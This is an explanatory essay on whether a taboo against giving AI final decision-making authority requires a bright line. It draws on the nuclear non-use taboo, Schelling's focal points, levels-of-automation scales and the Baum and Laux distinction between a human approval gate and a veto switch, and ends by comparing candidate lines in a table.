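# Whether a taboo on giving AI final authority needs a bright line, and whether one can be drawn

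## Taboos, bright lines and the degrees of handing a decision to a machine

A taboo on giving AI final authority would be a shared prohibition on letting a machine make the last decision in certain grave matters, such as whom to kill in war or whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The nearest precedent is the restraint on using nuclear weapons, which the economist Thomas Schelling attributed largely to the simplicity of the line between using one and not using one. The matching demand for AI is *human final authority*, meaning that a person makes the last decision. Saying what would meet that demand is harder than it looks, even in an ordinary office.

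Suppose a welfare office runs software that compares each claimant's file with past cases. It recommends that an officer stop a payment, and gives a risk score and two lines of reasons. The officer reads them and clicks "approve", and the payment stops. She had *formal authority*, the recognised right to decide, and the letter to the claimant carries her name. Whether she had *real authority*, meaning effective control over the outcome, depends on whether she opened the file, how many others were waiting and how often she has said no, none of which the click records. Who people think made the decision also depends on how the software is set up. Few would say that the software stopped the payment if it had only sorted the files by urgency, but many would if it had stopped payments by itself unless she objected within an hour.

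### What makes a prohibition a taboo

A taboo is a prohibition so widely felt that people condemn anyone who breaks it, or never consider breaking it, whatever the benefit in a particular case. Hungry people, for example, don't usually consider eating a neighbour's dog. The word comes from the Polynesian *tabu*, and in its strict anthropological sense, people do not reason about a taboo or discuss it. The political scientist T. V. Paul gives this strict sense in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts* (1995), but acknowledges that writers on nuclear weapons use the word more loosely, to mean an unwritten norm that rests on fear of the consequences.

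The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since, although the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 of them at the height of the arms race in the 1980s. American leaders in the 1950s had expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald wrote the fullest account of the non-use of nuclear weapons as a taboo, and much of her work distinguishes the taboo from similar things, such as law. When she described the taboo in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005), no treaty banned the use of nuclear weapons outright, and the World Court had declined in 1996 to say whether their use would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. A treaty banning the weapons came into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Many laws, in turn, have no taboo behind them.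 Parking on a yellow line, for example, is illegal but doesn't shock people.

A taboo also differs from a habit of restraint. For Tannenwald, the nuclear taboo is the belief that using nuclear weapons first would be wrong, not the fact that they haven't been used. A man who has never eaten snails has a habit, and his friends won't shun him if he tries one. Her evidence for the belief is largely how people talk. A remark that Paul relates supports her view. In October 1953, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said that "we must manage to remove the taboo" from the use of these weapons. Dulles wanted to be able to use them on the battlefield, so he had no reason to invent an obstacle. He was also speaking only eight years after Hiroshima, when non-use had hardly lasted long enough to be called a habit.

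Deterrence, in which a state holds back because it fears retaliation, is the hardest thing to separate from a taboo. Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), looks for cases in which the enemy could not have answered in kind. For about a decade after 1945, the United States had first a nuclear monopoly and then an overwhelming lead. It did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, or against Iraqi troops in the desert in 1991, where a small weapon would have been militarily useful and need not have killed many civilians. Britain did not use them in the Falklands War in 1982, and the Soviet Union did not use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. Weaker states also seem to have counted on this restraint. Paul lists five wars that states without nuclear weapons started against states that had them or, in Israel's case, were widely thought to, and he argues that the attackers expected the norm to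 hold.

These cases show that deterrence cannot be the whole explanation, but not how much of the rest is due to the taboo. Tannenwald calls the taboo a necessary part of the explanation and does not claim that it explains most of the record. The causes of something that did not happen are hard to establish. The major powers fought no conventional wars with one another in the same decades, so a general reluctance to fight may account for some of what looks like reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

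Paul came to think the word "taboo" too strong. Paul (2010) argues in *Taboo or tradition?* that a taboo, in the strict sense, forbids talk of breaking it, whereas nuclear states keep military plans for nuclear use and have considered it in several crises. The record supports at least this point. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024) recounts that during the Berlin Crisis of 1961, advisers gave President Kennedy a four-phase plan that ended in general nuclear war. Paul instead proposes a *tradition of non-use*, which his book *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) calls an "accustomed obligation". In his account, governments know how horrible the effects would be, so they expect nuclear use to badly damage the user's reputation. That expectation leads them to deter themselves, and repeated restraint becomes a practice that others rely on.

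The two accounts differ about what could end the restraint. On Paul's account, states can alter the tradition if circumstances are pressing enough. *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?*, an essay on the website of the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, points out that any violation also ends a tradition by definition. A taboo can survive violations, as the incest taboo does, because the outcry over each one reaffirms it. The evidence on how strongly ordinary people feel favours Paul. *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment with American respondents, found only a weak aversion to nuclear use, which depended mostly on how useful the weapon would be. But answering a survey is very different from ordering a nuclear strike, and Tannenwald's claim is largely about the people who give such orders.

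The strict sense of taboo, a prohibition that nobody may even discuss, is of little help for AI because governments already debate in public how much to let machines decide. The nuclear precedent can support only the looser sense, in which people can discuss the act but would still condemn it.

### Bright lines, focal points, rules and standards

Tannenwald calls the nuclear taboo a "bright line" norm, because the first use of a nuclear weapon would immediately put everyone in a different world. A *bright line* is a boundary that sorts every case into allowed or forbidden by an easily recognised feature, without any judgement of degree. "No shoes in the house" is an example, because any visitor can follow it and anyone can check by looking at the visitor's feet.

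The host could instead have asked guests to keep the floor reasonably clean. Lawyers would call that a *standard*, because what it forbids is judged case by case, whereas a *rule* fixes in advance what is forbidden. The no-shoes rule is also a bright line, but many rules are not. A street sign that allows parking from nine to four on alternate weekdays for holders of permit B settles everything in advance, yet a driver may still struggle to work out whether she can park there.

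A *focal point* is an option that people who cannot negotiate each expect the others to choose because it stands out. Two friends with dead phones lose each other in a museum, and both walk to the main entrance. It may not be the nearest place to meet, but each can guess that the other will think of it. A line can be bright without being focal. A blood-alcohol limit of 0.05 per cent is bright because a breathalyser reading shows which side of it a driver is on. But two countries setting their limits separately would have no particular reason to expect each other to choose 0.05, because it doesn't stand out from other numbers as zero does.

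Tannenwald argues that the nuclear line did not stand out in the same way from the start. In the 1950s some people held that a weapon is morally neutral and that everything depends on how an army uses it; President Eisenhower said in 1955 that nuclear weapons should be used "just exactly as you would use a bullet". The competing view, that any use is wrong, won only after a long political struggle in which an antinuclear movement and states without the bomb pressed for it against the wishes of the US government. Campaigners and diplomats then had to defend the line while engineers blurred it by building smaller and less destructive warheads. Tannenwald concludes that focal points depend on culture, politics and who the actors are. If she is right, people may still be able to draw a line between human and machine decisions, even though no obvious one exists now.

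### Ten ways to share a decision with a machine

Engineers have had terms for the welfare officer's situation for decades. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up a scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and their version is paraphrased below.

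| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Sets out all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
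| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it "decides" to |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the person |

The officer who clicks "approve" works at level 5, which has an approval requirement: nothing happens until a person says yes. If payments instead stopped unless she objected within the hour, her office would be at level 6, which has a veto window: the machine acts unless a person stops it in time. Levels 2 to 4 are *decision support*, in which machine output informs a decision that a person formally makes.

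Software that only sorts the officer's files by urgency has no obvious place in the table. Parasuraman and his co-authors dealt with such cases by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so an officer may make every choice herself, at level 2 or 3, from a file that software has already gathered, summarised and scored. They wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity."

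The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the scale more fundamentally. Its single column implies that more automation always means less human control, but he thinks designers can raise or lower the two separately. A surgical robot is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control of the incision than her hand would. An airbag is highly automated and leaves the driver no control, since there is no time for any. A land mine has little automation and allows little human control. Shneiderman notes that Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people took the levels. This is a good objection to using the table to measure how much control a person has. It is a weaker objection to using the table as a list of arrangements, and a prohibition would have to name an arrangement.

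### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually use only three categories. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, defines them in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026). A human is *in the loop* when the weapon requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets", which it attributes to a 2012 US Defense Department definition. A human *on the loop* supervises a weapon that can choose and strike targets on its own, and she can stop an attack. A human is *out of the loop* when the system runs without her.

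Of the ten levels, "on the loop" fits level 6 best, and "out of the loop" covers the highest levels. "In the loop" covers levels 1 to 5, so it describes both a commander who picks a target from her own maps and one who taps "approve" on the fortieth machine-selected target of the night.

The department's policy of that year, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), uses different terms: semi-autonomous, human-supervised and autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted in DefenceTalk's *Pentagon*, 2012). The revised directive of 2023 expressly counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Under that definition, a weapon is still autonomous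 even if an operator can interrupt it.

The 2012 directive defined these classes but banned none of them outright. It allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, so long as they did not select humans as targets. Three senior officials had to approve lethal uses outside the listed categories, once before formal development and again before fielding. The directive also required every system to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a standard in the sense given above, because someone must decide in each case what level is appropriate.

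Even insiders have mistaken that standard for a rule. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that department policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, replied in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that he was "simply wrong". His error is some evidence that people remember the policy as a rule that a human must authorise each engagement.

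### The question in two parts

Whether the nuclear precedent can carry over to AI depends on whether a lasting taboo needs a bright line and, separately, on whether human final authority offers one.

One view is that a taboo needs a bright line, because once people accept a small exception they have no obvious place to stop. Another is that a taboo can work without one, because people can keep condemning the clear cases while they argue about borderline cases.

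Some hold that a bright line can be drawn at human authority, because a machine that cannot act until a person says yes differs in kind from one that can act without approval. Others hold that this line disappears because assistance comes in degrees, and a machine that gathers the facts, ranks the options and drafts the answer may settle the outcome long before anyone approves it.

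## The case that a lasting taboo needs a bright line

Thomas Schelling made most of the case that a taboo needs a bright line. He started by asking how two warring armies that can't negotiate come to observe the same limits, when each wants to win but neither wants the war to become as destructive as it could. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) answered that each side looks for a limit it can expect the other to notice, and that such limits are hardly ever matters of degree. Forty-five years later he used much the same reasoning to explain why nobody had used a nuclear weapon since Nagasaki.

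### Limits that enemies can find without talking

Schelling tested the idea on an informal sample of people. In one puzzle, two commanders hold positions on the same map, which has roads, buildings and a river. Each wants as much land as he can get, but must send his troops to a line without knowing what the other has ordered. If the lines overlap or leave a gap, the armies fight and both sides are worse off. Roughly two-thirds of the players on each side drew their line along the river. The other fifteen drew fourteen different lines, and only one of the 56 ways to match them against each other would have avoided a battle.

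The river didn't divide the land fairly, and a road might have served as well, but the map had several roads and only one river. A player who got less land usually had to accept the river as the line, because he couldn't expect his opponent to think of the same alternative. Schelling's phrase for this is "If not here, where?"

The same reasoning applies to retreats and concessions. An army that has fallen back to the river can make a stand there, and its enemy will expect it to. If it falls back another half mile, nothing marks the new position as the last one. A negotiator who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm there, but if he comes down to 49, the other side will assume that he will keep conceding.

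Schelling used such cases to build an argument about war. Rivals who can't bargain need a limit that each expects the other to see. A difference in kind stands out, while a point on a continuum looks much like the points on either side of it, so neither rival can count on the other to choose it. Once one side crosses a limit that stands out, there is no obvious next place to stop, so the other has reason to think that all the limits are gone.

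Schelling's best-known example is poison gas, which the armies in Europe did not use against each other in the Second World War. They could have followed many other rules, such as gas only against soldiers, gas only for the defending side, or no gas without warning. Schelling thought that some of these rules made sense and that many might have been more even-handed. But enemies can't settle by guessing how much gas is allowed, where and in what circumstances, and a rule of "no gas" avoids those questions.

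Schelling repeated the passage in *Arms and Influence* (1966) and extended it to nuclear weapons. If a country may use ten nuclear weapons, he asked, why not eleven, or a hundred? If it may use them on troops in the field, how close to a village may those troops be? If it makes a single exception for a uniquely important bridge, he argued, its generals will soon find a second target almost as important. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints long extracts from the book.

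In his 1960 book, Schelling proposed a test in which several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize only if they all write the same one. They may limit the size of the weapons, the targets, the users, the number per week or anything else. Schelling predicted that people who wrote something simple and all-or-none would match others, while people who wrote anything finer would match few or none. He reported no results, and he said the exercise could not prove which limits would hold in a war.

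The argument is weaker when the parties can talk, and Schelling himself gave a good example. The Geneva conventions had detailed rules on matters like the treatment of prisoners and the marking of hospital roofs. He wrote in the 1966 book that the countries fighting the Second World War kept to these rules to a remarkable extent, mostly because each side wanted the other to do the same. Diplomats had agreed on the details in peacetime, so nobody had to guess at them during the war.

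Schelling thought that conspicuous outcomes attract people even in open negotiation. After long argument over how much each country should pay towards a postwar relief agency, governments settled on a round number, one per cent of national product. But negotiators can be drawn to simple terms without needing them. Governments can negotiate about AI for years, so his reasoning doesn't show that a treaty on AI must be simple. His reasoning is stronger for unwritten restraint, and for the days after an alleged breach, when each side has to guess whether the other still considers itself bound.

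### Small bombs, clean bombs and a border

People who wanted to treat nuclear weapons like other weapons had a good technical argument. By 1960 engineers had built nuclear weapons small enough for ground troops to use, and some were less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Schelling conceded that the physical differences no longer gave much reason to treat them as a separate class. He attributed the distinction to people's expectations, since there was a strong tradition that nuclear weapons were different and each side knew that the other knew it.

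Some military planners believed that the taboo on nuclear weapons should cover only bombs on the scale of Hiroshima, not smaller ones. Schelling (2005) replied in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, that "size was no excuse from the curse". He had heard two explanations for this. Some people felt that anything nuclear belonged in a class of its own, and that anyone who had to ask why would not understand the answer. Others reasoned in terms of bright lines and slippery slopes. Both groups expected that once an army used nuclear weapons in combat, nobody would be able to confine them.

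The neutron bomb was a design for a small nuclear weapon whose neutrons would kill at distances where its blast and heat were fairly moderate. Its promoters advertised it as a way to kill soldiers without flattening towns. Opponents objected partly because it was less destructive. They argued that commanders would be tempted to use it where they would never use an ordinary nuclear weapon, which would blur the "firebreak" between nuclear and conventional war. They made this argument in the early 1960s and again during the Carter administration, when the public reaction kept the bomb out of production. Schelling considered the argument valid, "whether or not it deserved to be decisive".

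Some proposed nuclear explosions had no military purpose. Engineers suggested using them to dig river beds in northern Russia, a canal for the waters of the Nile and harbours in developing countries. A scheme from the 1970s would have set off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns to make steam for electricity. Schelling saw American arms controllers and energy analysts dismiss it unanimously, without argument. The worry about digging with bombs was that people would get used to nuclear explosions. In 1960, Schelling had suggested that a government wanting to wear down the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons could start by using "nuclear dynamite" to move earth.

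As these cases show, keeping a bright line simple means giving up things that may be harmless or even useful, such as a source of clean electricity. Schelling accepted this drawback, writing in 1960 that the only limit two rivals can both find may be a nuisance to both. A ban on final decisions by machines would have a similar drawback, because it would also cover cases in which the machine decides better than the official does.

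During the Korean War, the United States did not bomb air bases on the Chinese side of the Yalu River, which separates North Korea from China. Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets so that their raids would count as coming from Korea. The land is much the same on both banks, but if American forces had crossed the river, the Chinese could not have used any line further inside China to predict where the advance would stop. Schelling remarked that even General MacArthur could not have argued that going "a little bit" into China didn't matter because it was only a little bit.

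Nationality worked in a similar way. The United States supplied Israel with ammunition even in wartime. But Schelling thought people would see one company of American infantry as greater participation than $5 billion worth of fuel, ammunition and spare parts.

The Yalu River limit in the Korean War is a closer precedent for AI than the taboo on gas. "No gas" sets the limit at zero, but hardly anyone proposes that officials should have no help from machines. A line at human authority would have to divide a range of accepted practice, as the Yalu did, with ferocious fighting allowed on one side and none on the other. The Yalu shows that a bright line doesn't have to be at zero. However, it was a well-known border before the war began. The boundary between a machine that waits for approval and one that acts unless someone objects is not already established, and most people have never heard of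 it.

### Dulles, Eisenhower and Johnson

If the distinction depended on shared belief, a government might hope to destroy it by announcing that it didn't share the belief. John Foster Dulles tried this, and Schelling commented that people don't easily get rid of a taboo by declaring it extinct. In February 1953 Dulles told the National Security Council, the president's main forum for defence policy, that the United States should break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. His remark about removing the taboo followed in October. A few weeks later Eisenhower approved a policy document under which, if war came, nuclear weapons would be "as available for use as other munitions". Six months after that, American officials told a closed NATO meeting that the weapons must be treated as having become conventional. Schelling took this history from *Danger and Survival* (1988)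 by McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser.

Using nuclear weapons might have done more to make them acceptable than declarations about them did. When Vietnamese forces besieged the French at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Dulles and Admiral Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed using atomic bombs. According to Bundy, they had in mind both the local military benefit and the chance to make such bombs internationally acceptable. Later in the 1950s, the United States conspicuously shipped nuclear artillery to Taiwan while China was threatening Quemoy, a small Nationalist-held island just off the mainland. Schelling thought Dulles may have seen Quemoy as a superb opportunity. Using short-range weapons against an invasion fleet, or against beaches with no civilians on them, might have persuaded the allies that nuclear weapons could be used like any others.

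China did not invade. Eisenhower had made his comparison with a bullet during a crisis over the same island in 1955, and Bundy and Schelling both judged that remark more an exhortation than a decision. But Schelling also believed that Eisenhower might have authorised a strike if China had invaded. The line therefore lasted through the 1950s partly because it was never tested by an invasion, so that decade is only moderate evidence that bright lines are strong.

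President Lyndon Johnson restated the distinction on Labor Day in 1964, in *Remarks in Cadillac Square, Detroit* (Johnson, 1964): "There is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon." No nation had used one against another for "19 peril-filled years", he said, and to do so now would be "a political decision of the highest order". Schelling was particularly struck by the nineteen years, which Johnson seemed to treat as an investment that even a very small bomb would waste. On this view, past restraint plays an important part in making the line, and people who think practice matters more than brightness can cite this.

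Johnson's speech also addressed who should decide to use nuclear weapons. His election opponent, Senator Barry Goldwater, had suggested letting NATO commanders decide when to use tactical ones, according to a newspaper report of the speech, The Press' *Nuclear Arms* (1964). In Time's *The Fear & the Facts*, Goldwater's running mate, William Miller, warned that it "might be too late" by the time a commander under attack got the president on the telephone. Johnson told the Detroit crowd that no president "can divest himself of the responsibility for such a decision".

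So the speech drew two lines, one around a kind of weapon and one around the person who could order its use. The second is closer to the demand for human final authority. Miller's objection is the usual one against making a machine wait for approval. In an extract that Isegoria reproduces, Schelling wrote that the Korean War had already confirmed that the decision belonged to the president "in a real sense and not just nominally". In the terms used here, the president had real as well as formal authority.

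### How people can wear such a line away

Schelling said in his Nobel lecture that all-or-none thresholds are "often susceptible to undermining". Someone who dislikes the barrier may try to get around it when the stakes are high, or make an effort to break it when the stakes are low so that it won't be in the way later. Schelling applied the same reasoning in the 1966 book, where he wrote that if the American government had wanted lasting freedom to use nuclear weapons, it would have had a strong case for using them in Korea even without any military need.

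He changed his mind about what a first breach would do. In 1960 he wrote that a single use in a limited war would substantially discredit the limit "for all time". By 2005 he thought we don't know whether the tradition could have recovered if Truman had used the bomb in Korea or Nixon in Vietnam. People might have been horrified again, as they were by Hiroshima, and the taboo might have grown stronger. Or they might have concluded that nuclear weapons were effective and even saved lives, especially if the user had kept to military targets and faced an enemy without any. On the earlier view, a bright line is very fragile, and there is little hope for one that somebody has already crossed. On the later view, whether the line survives depends largely on how people react to the breach.

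Schelling's own career also includes an awkward episode. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, describes a memo on the Berlin crisis that Schelling wrote for the Kennedy administration in July 1961. Schelling advised that if fighting over West Berlin went badly for the West, the United States should choose its nuclear weapons and targets for the message they would send to Soviet leaders, and that destroying the targets would be incidental. Bundy noted that the memo had made a deep impression on the president.

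Paul Nitze, a senior defence official under Kennedy, thought the plan was foolish. If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, the Americans would answer with twelve, and eventually one side would decide to strike first with everything. Schelling himself had written something very similar about the lack of stopping places once the first weapon has gone off. He could have replied that he had only ever called new limits hard to find. In his 1960 appendix, he had in fact advised a country using nuclear weapons for the first time to worry less about the battle than about the precedents it was setting. Still, his willingness to plan for finding a limit after the line had been crossed suggests that he didn't take "no natural stopping place" as literally as some of his readers do.

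### Coordination, detection and small steps

People who favour bright lines usually have three advantages in mind. A bright line may help rivals coordinate by giving them a limit they can all find. It also makes violations easier to detect. Finally, it makes small steps easier to resist, which matters even to a person with no rivals.

Schelling treated coordinating on a limit and detecting violations of it as separate problems. He wrote in 1960 that the need for qualitative limits is "not just a matter of making violations easy to recognize". A limit can solve one problem without solving the other. The 0.05 per cent alcohol limit is easy to check, but people would find it hard to guess without being told. Two hostile governments could quickly settle on "no secret stockpiles" even if neither could inspect the other's warehouses.

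How much detection matters is easier to see with numbers. The following is an illustration with made-up values. Two rivals hold back in every period. Either of them can break the limit and make a one-time gain *g*. The other notices with probability *p*. If it notices, mutual restraint ends for good, and the side that broke the limit loses *L* in every period from then on. The discount factor *d* says how much the next period counts compared with this one, so *d* = 0.9 means that a loss next year weighs nine-tenths as much as the same loss today. The future losses add up to *dL* + *d*²*L* + *d*³*L* and so on, which comes to *dL* / (1 − *d*). Breaking the limit does not pay as long as

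*g* ≤ *d* × *p* × *L* / (1 − *d*)

Suppose *g* = 2, *L* = 1 and *d* = 0.9. The whole stream of future losses is then worth 9 today, so the line holds only if *p* × 9 is at least 2, which means the other side's chance of detecting a breach must be at least about 0.22. With the other values fixed, the line holds if *p* is 0.9, because the expected loss from a breach is 8.1 and the gain is only 2. If *p* is 0.1, the expected loss falls to 0.9 and the line fails.

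Even certain detection may not deter leaders who care little about what happens after next year. If *d* is only 0.5, all the future losses together are worth 1 to them, so they would still take a gain of 2.

False accusations make things worse in two ways. First, they can end restraint even when nobody has cheated. If each period brings a one-in-ten chance that a rival mistakes innocent conduct for a breach, restraint between two honest parties will last about ten periods on average. Second, a government that expects to be accused anyway has less to lose by cheating, because the arrangement probably won't last. With the numbers above and that one-in-ten chance, the probability of catching a real breach has to rise from about 0.22 to about 0.52 to deter cheating. If the innocent were accused as often as the guilty, nobody would have any reason to hold back.

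A vague limit does badly on both counts, because people can mistake real breaches for borderline cases and borderline cases for breaches. A limit set at the first use of a nuclear weapon in war does well on both, because that use would be very hard to hide and hard to mistake for anything else. An official's click on "approve" looks the same whether or not she read the file, so a simple rule that a human must decide might still have a low *p*.

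The calculation applies to rivals who hold back out of self-interest, but someone who feels a taboo doesn't weigh *g* against anything. Detection probably matters most while a prohibition is new, and afterwards for people who never came to feel the taboo.

The third advantage of a bright line is that it helps people resist the temptation to take a small first step. Schelling's lecture gives the examples of the recovering alcoholic's "one little drink" and the fear that an army allowed any nuclear weapons could not be stopped from moving to bigger ones. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, describes several ways one step can lead to the next. Sometimes the first step makes the next one cheaper, as when a city that has put up street cameras to watch for crime can start keeping the recordings at little extra cost. Sometimes people's attitudes shift,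 because they take a practice's legality as a sign that it is all right. And sometimes each change is too small for anyone to bother opposing. All three could happen in the welfare office without anyone hiding anything. Its software might sort the files one year, recommend decisions the next, and after that handle the routine cases by itself.

The blogger Scott Alexander called the remedy a "Schelling fence" in *Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes* (2012). He imagined someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him one per cent more willing to commit murder. One pill seems harmless. But after taking it, Gandhi minds murder slightly less, so he is readier to take a second, and each pill makes the next easier to accept. Alexander advised choosing a stopping point beforehand, such as five pills, and setting a penalty for going past it.

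The limit of five is arbitrary. Two enemies who could not talk would never both guess it, but Gandhi doesn't need anyone to guess it, because he both chose the limit and has to keep it. An office could also hold off gradual automation with a limit that looks arbitrary to outsiders. But it would have to set the limit before the first step, and expect someone to ask later why it can't go one step further.

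## The case that human authority can be defined by a clear test

An office that wants a less arbitrary limit than Gandhi's five pills can ask what would happen if nobody came to work. Suppose the welfare office's software has prepared 200 letters refusing benefits, and the officer who deals with them is off sick. No letters go out if each needs her approval, but all 200 do if each is sent unless she objects within an hour.

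Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, turn this kind of difference into a definition. They complain that people use "human in the loop" for very different arrangements, such as someone who labels examples for a learning system and a manager who could override a hiring recommendation but doesn't have to. They suggest asking what the process can do without the person, instead of where she stands in relation to a loop.

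### A gate and a switch

Baum and Laux define a person as *in the loop* of a decision process if and only if the process cannot effectively produce any decision without her contribution. She is *on the loop* if the process produces decisions by default, but she can step in to prevent, change or override them. They compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch.

On the ten-level automation scale, each level gives the machine a little more authority than the one before. Baum and Laux argue that the step from level 5 to level 6 differs in kind, because it replaces an approval requirement with a veto window. Up to level 5, the machine does more and more of the work, but no letters go out while the officer is ill. At level 6, 200 do. Giving her a week to object instead of an hour would make her job easier, but if she were ill all week, the 200 letters would still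 go out at the end of it.

Like "no gas", an approval requirement sets a limit at zero. It allows any amount of machine help, but no decision that no person has approved.

Once an office has given up the approval requirement, it has no similar place to stop. Baum and Laux count as "on the loop" someone who watches a live dashboard and can intervene at once, someone who reads the logs every week and adjusts the software for next time, and someone who only sets limits on the software beforehand. An office that accepted the live dashboard would find it hard to explain why weekly log reviews went too far.

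An officer who approves letters routinely is still in the loop. Baum and Laux count her as a gate if a letter has no effect until she signs it, even if she approved the last thousand without pausing. Their definition includes the word "effectively" because a draft refusal in the software is not yet a decision.

Baum and Laux treat silence differently. Suppose the office has an hour to veto each letter before it goes out, and the officer reads a file, agrees with the refusal and lets the hour run out. In their view, she made no causal difference to that letter, which would have gone out even if she had been asleep, though she may well feel that she decided. They still value her attention, because she would have stopped a faulty letter, and they regard this readiness as a large part of good oversight.

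If she does stop a letter, her action is necessary to that claimant's outcome, just as an approver's would be. Someone who saw only that case could therefore mistake a veto window for an approval requirement. The difference shows only across all the cases the process might handle.

### What counts as one process

The definition applies to a person and a process, so anyone using it has to specify the process. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but chooses its own route unless she overrides it. She is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. In an emergency, the car brakes too fast for her to intervene, although she may be able to adjust beforehand how readily it brakes.

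The same problem could arise at the welfare office. Suppose the software stops payments by itself when the risk score is above 0.95 and passes all other cases to the officer. If we count this as one process, she is not in the loop, because some payments stop without her. If we count it as two, she is in the loop only for the lower scores. The office could then truthfully announce that an officer approves every decision in the "reviewed" group, without mentioning the group that nobody reviews.

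It also matters where the process begins. Somebody had to switch the software on this morning before any letter could go out. If that counted as having a human in the loop, almost every machine would have one. Baum and Laux avoid this result by looking at individual decisions. In their account, a person who sets limits in advance shapes the range of possible decisions but doesn't make any of them.

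A click on "approve all" is harder to handle. Read literally, the definition puts the officer in the loop for all 200 letters, because each letter needed that click. A defender of the line would have to add that every case needs its own approval. The definition also needs a small change for offices where either of two officers may approve a letter. Neither officer is necessary, since the other could have approved it, so the rule should require approval from some human rather than a particular one.

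The hardest boundary to draw is between a decision and the work that leads up to it. Baum and Laux mention the *SCHUFA* case, in which the European Union's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. They say their causal analysis helps to frame this legal question but doesn't settle it. A taboo could draw the boundary by the effect on the person. Anything that changes what a claimant receives would count as a decision and need human approval, while a score, a ranking or a draft would not. This test is fairly clear, but it leaves much of the machine's influence outside the taboo.

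Baum and Laux treat that influence as a separate matter. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside her own reading of the case could have reached the same view without the score, while a surgeon who sees the edges of a tumour only through an augmented-reality display could not have made the same judgement without the display. Both are in the loop, because nobody is sentenced or operated on until they act. Baum and Laux accept that dependence on the machine comes in degrees, but hold that a person is either necessary to the outcome or not. If they are right, evidence that officials rely heavily on machines would not make the definition less clear, though it could show that the definition protects less than people hoped.

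### Four tests and six candidates

Baum and Laux offer a vocabulary and don't propose a taboo. A clear definition is only part of what a taboo would need. Schelling left no checklist, but his argument and arms controllers' concern with verification together suggest four tests of a usable line:

- It stands out, so that people who can't consult each other would still choose it.
- It is yes-or-no, so that nobody has to argue about how much is too much.
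- An outsider can check whether someone has crossed it.
- It tracks what people care about, so that they have a reason to condemn anyone who crosses it.

A taboo has to pass the last test because it depends on people condemning violations, whereas Schelling's commanders on the map only wanted to avoid a battle. The match between the line and what people care about can be rough, as the restraint on even the smallest nuclear weapons shows. When someone claims a benefit, people presumably care that whoever decided the claim looked at the claimant's circumstances, could have decided otherwise and will answer for the result.

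The line could be an approval requirement or a veto window. A government could also publish a list of decisions that only humans may make, ban AI from a whole function, or require that a *natural person* (the legal term for a human being, as opposed to a company) hold an office or sign a document.

The remaining candidate is a one-way rule that Nowak (2026) proposes in *AllotNet* for software that helps aid agencies choose whom to help first. The software may rank households and build a queue for a human to review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". Nowak argues that technology can change work quickly where a mistake only wastes a trip, but should change it slowly where a mistake denies someone aid, and that the last word should stay with a human whom people can ask "why?". Nowak has trained the model only on an invented population, so the paper offers no evidence of how the rule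 works in a real agency.

The table gives a rough judgement of how each candidate does.

| Candidate line | Stands out | Yes-or-no | An outsider can check | Tracks what people care about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval requirement | Yes | Yes, once the process is clear | Partly: the click, but not the thought behind it | Weakly |
| Veto window | No: one length looks much like another | Only if the length is fixed | Partly: silence leaves little trace | Partly: depends on who is watching |
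| Published list of human decisions | Partly: a short list of grave matters might | Only if "human decision" has a definition | Partly: the list, but not how people follow it | Yes, if the entries are well chosen |
| One-way rule | Fairly well | Mostly: delay and low ranking are borderline | Partly: every refusal needs a human behind it | Mostly |
| Ban on any AI in a function | Yes | Mostly: "AI" needs a definition | Poorly: private use is easy to hide | Partly: it also excludes useful help |
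| Natural-person rule | Yes | Mostly: a title may not be an office | Yes, as far as the name goes | Weakly |

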